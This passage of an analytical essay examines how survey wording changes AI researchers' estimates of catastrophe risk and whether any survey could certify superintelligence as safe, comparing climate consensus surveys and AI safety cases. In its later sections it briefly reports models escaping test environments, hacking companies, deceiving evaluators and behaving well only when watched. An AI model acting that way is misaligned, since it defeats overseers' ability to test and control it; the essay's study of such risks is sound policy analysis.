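Adamczewski asks people not to reduce the survey to the year when the chance that full automation is feasible reaches 50%. If there is room for only one sentence, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A range is better than a single year, but this sentence omits the 40% chance that the combined forecast gives to dates outside the range, and the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, which is longer than the range.

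For the 2023 dates, a short paragraph can do better:

Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047 (2040 when asked for years, 2057 when asked for probabilities). Those asked about every occupation instead gave a 50% chance by 2116. We don't know why the dates differ so much. Individual forecasts also varied widely. Among those who were asked about every task and answered in years, the middle 70% put the 50% point between 7 and 50 years away.

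AI Impacts summarized its results on extinction in two sentences. It reported a median of 5% or more, with a third to a half of respondents giving at least 10%, and then added that these results were across four questions. A writer who needs a short headline could leave out the numbers and write "AI researchers disagree about when machines could do all human work, and their answers depend on how the question is asked".

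## Whether one wording could certify that superintelligence is safe

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text of the one-sentence statement. The signatories want superintelligence banned until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that its development "will be done safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports it. A government that adopted the first condition would have to find out whether scientists agreed, and the obvious way is to ask them.

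### What the Statement leaves undefined

The Statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, how safe the development has to be, or which system they are judging. That may be sensible in a sentence meant to attract signatures from bishops and actors as well as computer scientists, but a survey team would have to settle all four points.

The signatories' comments, which Hardin collects, differ a lot on how safe superintelligence must be and who needs to know that it is safe. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them. Stuart Russell describes the Statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". A car with good brakes and airbags has adequate safety measures but can still kill someone. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US national security official, names AI's developers and their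 funders as the people who need to know that it can't escape human control, and he doesn't mention scientists in general.

The system respondents are asked to judge is also unclear. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all" of them. A machine that beats everybody at 60% of cognitive tasks meets only the first definition. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, 5.9% said superintelligence already exists and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Respondents to a question about "superintelligence" would therefore disagree about whether they were judging a product they can use today or a machine that doesn't exist yet.

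People describe even the institute's own opinion poll loosely. Hardin says that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) describes the same 64% as wanting an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development. Someone could hold the first view and reject the second, because advanced AI includes many systems far from superintelligent.

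### Two pass rules and four wordings

A government using the 2023 ESPAI answers to decide whether superintelligence is safe could require the median estimate of the chance of disaster to be below 10%. It could instead require that fewer than half of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The table applies both rules to the four wordings, using the results that Grace and colleagues published.

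| Wording | Median | Share giving 10% or more | Median below 10%? | Fewer than half give 10% or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | 5% | 38% | Pass | Pass |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% | Pass | Pass |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 5% | 47% | Pass | Pass |
| The same, through loss of control | 10% | 51% | Fail | Fail |

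The two rules give the same result unless the answers split exactly in half. If the middle answer is below 10%, more than half of the answers are below 10%, so fewer than half are 10% or more. A government that reported a pass under both rules would have only one piece of evidence, and whether it passed at all would depend on which wording it had picked.

The question on loss of control also failed very narrowly. About 340 of the 661 people who answered it gave 10% or more, and if ten of them had given 9% instead, that wording would have passed too. The general version would have failed in 2024, when its median rose to 10%.

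A pass under either rule wouldn't show that superintelligence is safe. A median of 5% means the typical researcher saw a 1 in 20 chance of extinction or something similar, and no regulator would approve an aircraft with that level of risk. The rules also ignore how high the answers in the upper half are. If 51% of researchers answered 9% and the other 49% answered 90%, the group would pass even though its mean answer was almost 49%.

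Answers to these questions include respondents' own forecasts of regulation. If a ban on superintelligence were in force and a researcher expected it to last, she would give a low figure for the risk *because* of the ban, and the government might then take that figure as a reason to lift it. To avoid this, the question has to tell respondents to assume that a developer goes ahead with building superintelligence.

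The wording mattered only because the limit was close to the answers. Every version would have failed with a 1% limit and passed with a 20% limit.

### "Developers can build superintelligence safely"

The simplest wording asks researchers whether they agree that developers can build superintelligence safely. A researcher could agree because she thinks a careful team could do it with twenty years of work, even if she also thinks the companies now competing have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. She would reject the wording in the Statement on Superintelligence, that it "will be done safely".

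Changing "can" to "will" fixes this, but respondents must still decide how sure they need to be before agreeing. One researcher may agree at 70% confidence, while another may require 99.9%. People's tendency to agree with survey statements would also raise the number who agree.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far the public's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In the same survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The two results don't conflict, since a researcher can think the public worries about the wrong things and still be worried herself. But a government that wanted a reassuring majority could have got one by asking about misunderstandings.

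### A probability below a limit

A more precise wording would be: "If a company builds superintelligence by 2035, what is the probability that this causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power?" The government would decide in advance the highest probability it would accept. This question avoids the circularity above because it is conditional on a company building superintelligence, and it gives a deadline for building it. It doesn't specify which company or what safeguards, so respondents would still have to guess those.

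Asking researchers for a percentage can't verify that the risk from superintelligence is acceptably low. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual, and a government might want a limit at least that strict for the risk of everyone dying at once. Many people round their answers to whole percentages, and even 1% is 10,000 times that limit.

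Letting people enter decimals doesn't solve the problem. If 2,777 researchers typed zero and one typed 1%, the mean would be 3.6 in a million, which would fail the test because of one person's answer. The median has the opposite fault, since it could pass even if almost half the researchers expected a catastrophe.

Even if everybody answered "one in a million", we couldn't tell whether they were right. We can check a weather forecaster who says 30% by looking at a few hundred of her forecasts. But if a group gave one in a million for each of 1,000 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each was one in 1,000, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them happened and the group's record looked perfect. A team would need about three million trials without a failure to show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a million, and nobody can run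 that many trials of superintelligence.

Very small estimates also have to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind them. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set this out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. The chance of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

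Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a billion if a safety argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times a limit of one in a million, and the one in a billion hardly matters. A researcher would need to be extraordinarily sure of a new argument before she could honestly answer "one in a million".

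A survey can avoid asking for tiny probabilities by asking people whether the risk exceeds their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of national security experts that did something like this, and 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This kind of question is easier to answer, but it hides both the expert's estimate of the risk and their limit. An expert who sees a 5% risk and accepts 1% gives the same answer as one who sees 30% and accepts 20%.

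Some researchers also decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others said the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. The team would have to decide in advance how to count that third group. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 40 give at least 10%, 35 give less and 25 refuse to estimate. Those 40 are 40% of all the researchers, which is a pass, but 53% of the 75 who gave a number, which is a fail. If the aim is to show that scientists agree on safety, the team should count people who say that nobody knows as not agreeing.

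### "Proven safe"

A survey could also ask, "Has anyone proven that superintelligence is safe?" This might not be the most demanding of the candidate wordings, despite how it sounds, because respondents may understand "proven" differently. To a mathematician, a proof starts from stated assumptions and leaves no room for error. No machine that operates in the physical world can meet that standard, and she would also answer no for aircraft, lifts and aspirin. An engineer may call a design proven once it has worked for ten years, so he might say yes to a system that has passed a long series of tests.

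The ban would be permanent, whatever the evidence, if the sample included enough mathematicians, and it might end too early if the sample included enough engineers. The survey team could avoid this by defining "proven", but it would then have to specify the tests and the acceptable failure rate, which would make the word unnecessary.

### A named system and its evidence

A better question would ask about a specific system: "You have read the published safety report on system X. If its developer trains and releases X as the report describes, how likely is it to cause a catastrophe within ten years?" The question would also need to define "catastrophe", for example as the death of more than 10% of humanity. Respondents wouldn't have to guess which system, developer or safeguards the question is about, and they could say which part of the report they doubt.

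Under this wording, the report would have to be written before the system existed, because the Statement would ban *development*. It could cover only the planned system's design and tests of weaker systems, and somebody would have to argue that the test results would apply to the new one. If governments let developers build the system first to test it, much of the danger might already exist. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies.

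The evidence may mislead even careful readers, because a system that behaves well only when watched would get an excellent safety report. TVW also mentions models that tried to deceive their evaluators. Few researchers would read hundreds of pages for $50, so the sample would be much smaller and might consist mostly of people with strong views. A result for version X would also be weak evidence about the safety of next month's update.

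Still, this question is closer than the others to what a regulator needs to know. Its main problems are a lack of evidence and time, whereas the phrase "proven safe" would be ambiguous even with perfect evidence.

### Whether development should go ahead

The last candidate, "Should developers go ahead with superintelligence now?", is about what to do and doesn't mention the risk. Researchers have answered several questions of this type about the pace of developing AI in general or the most advanced systems.

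In 2023, ESPAI asked respondents what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The Cybernews survey of October 2026 asked about the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models in development. Playtech gives the answers but not the question's exact wording, which makes the two questions hard to compare.

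| | ESPAI, 2023 | Cybernews, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Global AI progress | Frontier AI development |
| Pause | Not offered | 15.7% |
| Slower | 34.7% (4.8% "much", 29.9% "somewhat") | 39.2% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 25.5% |
| Faster | 38.4% (22.8% "somewhat", 15.6% "much") | At most 19.6% |

The Cybernews shares add up to 80.4%, and Playtech doesn't say how the rest divides between people who want to speed up and people with no opinion.

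The rise from 35% to 55% in three years may partly reflect growing support for slowing AI, since the same period brought much more capable systems and a series of incidents. But the change in wording could also have raised the figure. Frontier AI is the part of the field people worry about most, and a researcher may want frontier models to slow down and medical AI to speed up. She could have answered "somewhat faster" about AI in 2023 and "slow down" about frontier AI in 2026 without changing her mind. Adding a pause option also gave respondents one more cautious answer to choose. If we compare only the people who chose "slower", the rise is less than five points, though this leaves out people who would have chosen "much slower" if they hadn't been offered a pause.

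The 2026 sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with 102 answers, 56 of them for slowing or pausing. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the field, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, says that more than half favour slowing or stopping. That is accurate for the respondents but uncertain for AI researchers in general. Playtech's headline says that almost 40% want to slow down, because it leaves out the people who want a pause.

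Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed "as quickly as possible", while 29% supported doing so. Someone who is happy with the current speed should also say no to "as quickly as possible", so their answer can't be read as support for a slowdown.

None of these questions measures safety. A researcher who sees a 10% risk of extinction may still want to go ahead because she expects AI to cure diseases, or because she fears that China will build it first. Another may see no such risk but want a slowdown to protect jobs. ESPAI asks respondents to assume that all projects change speed together, which removes the worry about rivals. Dropping that assumption could change the answers a lot.

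In the Cybernews survey, the same researchers seem to support different conclusions depending on whether they are asked about risk or about pace. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten of the 103 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. Frontier AI therefore passes the rule that fewer than half may do so. It would have failed a rule requiring a majority to support keeping up the current pace, since more than half wanted to slow down or pause. Whether to go ahead is also a question about values, on which scientists have no special authority. The Statement addresses that separately by requiring public support.

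### What climate surveys show about consensus

Climate science is the usual example of a broad scientific consensus, but the size of that consensus also depends on the proposition. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 3,146 Earth scientists whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes, but the result depended on which scientists were counted. Among climatologists who published mostly on climate change, 75 out of 77 said yes, which is the source of one of the well-known 97% figures. Among economic geologists, who study things like ores and oil, the share was 50 points lower, at 47%.

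The proposition was also easy to accept, since someone who thought that people had caused a fifth of the warming could call that significant. For *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (2014), Bart Verheggen and colleagues asked 1,868 scientists for a more precise judgment: how much of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was due to human emissions of greenhouse gases. About 66% said more than half, or 84% excluding the roughly one-fifth who said that the share was unknown, that they didn't know, or something else. By one later count, fewer than half of all respondents both said "more than half" and were at least 95% sure of it.

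These surveys reached different people in different years, so differences in what they asked don't explain every gap between their results. But surveys of a single field can produce figures of 97%, 84%, 66% or under 50% without any scientist contradicting themselves. Sceptics quoted the low figures, and campaigners quoted the high ones.

AI researchers can look united in the same way. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 of them "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk accounted for only 3% of answers, and the piece concludes that researchers aren't concerned about it. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about disinformation, which she sees every day. When Cybernews asked respondents to pick the greatest risk of the next ten years from a list, 37.9%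 chose misuse by people and 20.4% chose AI systems whose goals differ from their designers'. Both surveys asked only for the top worry, so neither can show how many researchers think AI is safe.

Climate scientists used decades of temperature records and physics to establish that people are warming the planet, and the surveys came afterwards. With superintelligence, a survey might be used in place of evidence that doesn't exist yet.

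### The case for one fixed wording

If a government chooses one question, publishes it and keeps using it, developers know what they have to convince researchers of, and neither they nor the government can later pick the wording that produced the results they prefer. The answers can also be compared from year to year, even if the wording distorts them.

Supporters of a single wording can also argue that the wording effects in ESPAI appeared among people who were unsure. If researchers became nearly unanimous that a system was safe, small changes in the question would hardly matter, just as no fair rewording would get most climatologists to deny that the planet is warming. A strict limit would make up for any remaining effect of wording. This is a good argument, and the 2023 answers partly support it, since all four versions of the question fail a 1% limit.

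A single wording works less well once the answers have consequences. ESPAI respondents had nothing to gain from answering 0% instead of 5%. If the result decided whether a ban stayed in place, a researcher with shares in an AI company could answer 0%, and an opponent of the technology could answer 100%. With only one question, campaigners on both sides would also know which words to argue about, and could spend years persuading people that "controllably", for example, only means having an off switch.

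People also drop a question's wording when they repeat the number it produced. In November 2026, TVW quoted Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, as saying that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and it didn't ask respondents to assume that developers keep building AI. If a survey result seemed to certify that superintelligence is safe, people who favour building it would probably repeat that result without the question's wording too.

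### The case for several wordings that must all pass

If a single question can pass because of its wording, a test could ask several questions and require all of them to pass. With a 10% limit, this rule would have produced a fail in 2023, because the question about loss of control failed. If opinion is exactly at the limit, each wording has an even chance of passing. When five independent groups each answer a different wording, the chance that all five pass is 1 in 32. There is reason to make passing this hard, because mistakenly lifting a ban on superintelligence could be irreversible, whereas keeping the ban too long would delay the benefits by years.

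Using several wordings gives less protection if they share a fault. ESPAI's four versions all ask for percentages. If percentages make people overstate small risks or type 0% without thinking, all four answers will be wrong in the same way. A useful set would mix formats, such as a percentage, odds, a choice between narrow ranges and a comparison with a familiar risk.

Requiring every wording to pass also blocks systems that researchers consider safe. If each wording independently has a 95% chance of passing for such a system, five wordings all pass only 77% of the time, and ten all pass only 60% of the time. A single bad question, such as one asking whether superintelligence is "proven safe", would keep the ban in place forever.

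### The case for assessed evidence

The third approach leaves surveys out of the decision. Aircraft regulators require the manufacturer to show how each part can fail, how often, and what happens when it does, and independent specialists check the analysis for gaps. In several industries the developer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguishing arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that other measures would stop it from causing one, that it wouldn't try to, and that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for its safety.

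A developer cannot tell what to fix from a researcher's 5% estimate of the risk. But if a reviewer finds that the tests covered only English prompts, the developer can test other languages and the reviewer can assess the new results. A thousand researchers can all be wrong for the same reason. When safety is judged by assessing evidence instead of surveying opinions, one person who finds the flaw can outweigh them, as she should.

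But reviewers can fail badly too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and missed the danger that destroyed it. A company that wants permission to build superintelligence would be under far more pressure to assume its system was safe.

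Reviewers would probably also lack the evidence they need. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 912 researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% thought this more likely than not. 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. If the researchers are right, reviewers will have to rely heavily on how a system behaves in tests, which is weak evidence because the system may be able to recognise a test.

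Assessed evidence is nevertheless the only one of the three approaches that involves examining the system. It still requires judgment, because the reviewers have to answer some question at the end and other scientists have to decide whether to believe them. A survey can show whether the wider field accepts the reviewers' conclusion, much as the climate surveys showed that scientists accepted a conclusion they could check for themselves. It makes sense to require both the review and the survey, and to let the survey block approval but never grant it.

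### How the several-wordings procedure could work

A government that wanted such a check could proceed as follows.

1. Name the system, the developer and the safeguards, and publish the evidence.
2. Choose about five wordings in different formats, all of which assume that the developer goes ahead as described.
3. Interview test respondents about what each wording means to them, and drop any that they often misread.
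4. Publish the wordings, the limits, the list of eligible researchers and the treatment of blank answers.
5. Send each researcher one wording at random.
6. Pass the system only if the whole margin of error is on the safe side of the limit for every wording.
7. Repeat the survey when the developer changes the system.

ESPAI assigns its extinction questions at random, but this procedure would need a much larger sample. Suppose a wording passes if the team can show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of researchers put the risk above the limit. If the true share is 7%, a wording with about 560 answers has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that all five pass is only 33% (0.8⁵). For an 80% chance that all five pass, the team needs about 960 answers per wording, or 4,800 in total, which is three times as many as ESPAI got in 2024. At a response rate of 15%, that would take 32,000 invitations,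 and the 2023 team found only about 20,000 addresses.

Paying respondents $50 each would cost $240,000, which is trivial for an AI company or a government. The delay would be a bigger problem. AI Impacts released its latest answers 21 months after collecting them, and by then a developer would have replaced the system several times. A dedicated team could work much faster, but writing and testing the questions would still take months.

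The hardest part is deciding who should choose the wordings. At present, the survey team chooses them. AI Impacts added two of the extinction questions because "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous, according to its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* That change was reasonable, and AI Impacts could make it without asking anyone. If a survey decided whether a ban stays, the same freedom would give the survey team control over the result.

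People who distrust the wording may also refuse to take part. Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argued that asking in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics do the same, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole. Worried researchers might instead decline a survey whose questions came from AI companies.

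One solution is to let opponents write the questions together. Researchers who expect the system to pass and researchers who expect it to fail would each propose wordings. Either group could challenge a question that test respondents misunderstood, but could not reject one just because it disliked the likely answer. They would probably drop "proven safe" at this stage, because mathematicians and engineers would explain it differently in the interviews. The government would still have to decide who belongs to each group and set the limit, since no survey of researchers can settle how much risk the public should accept.
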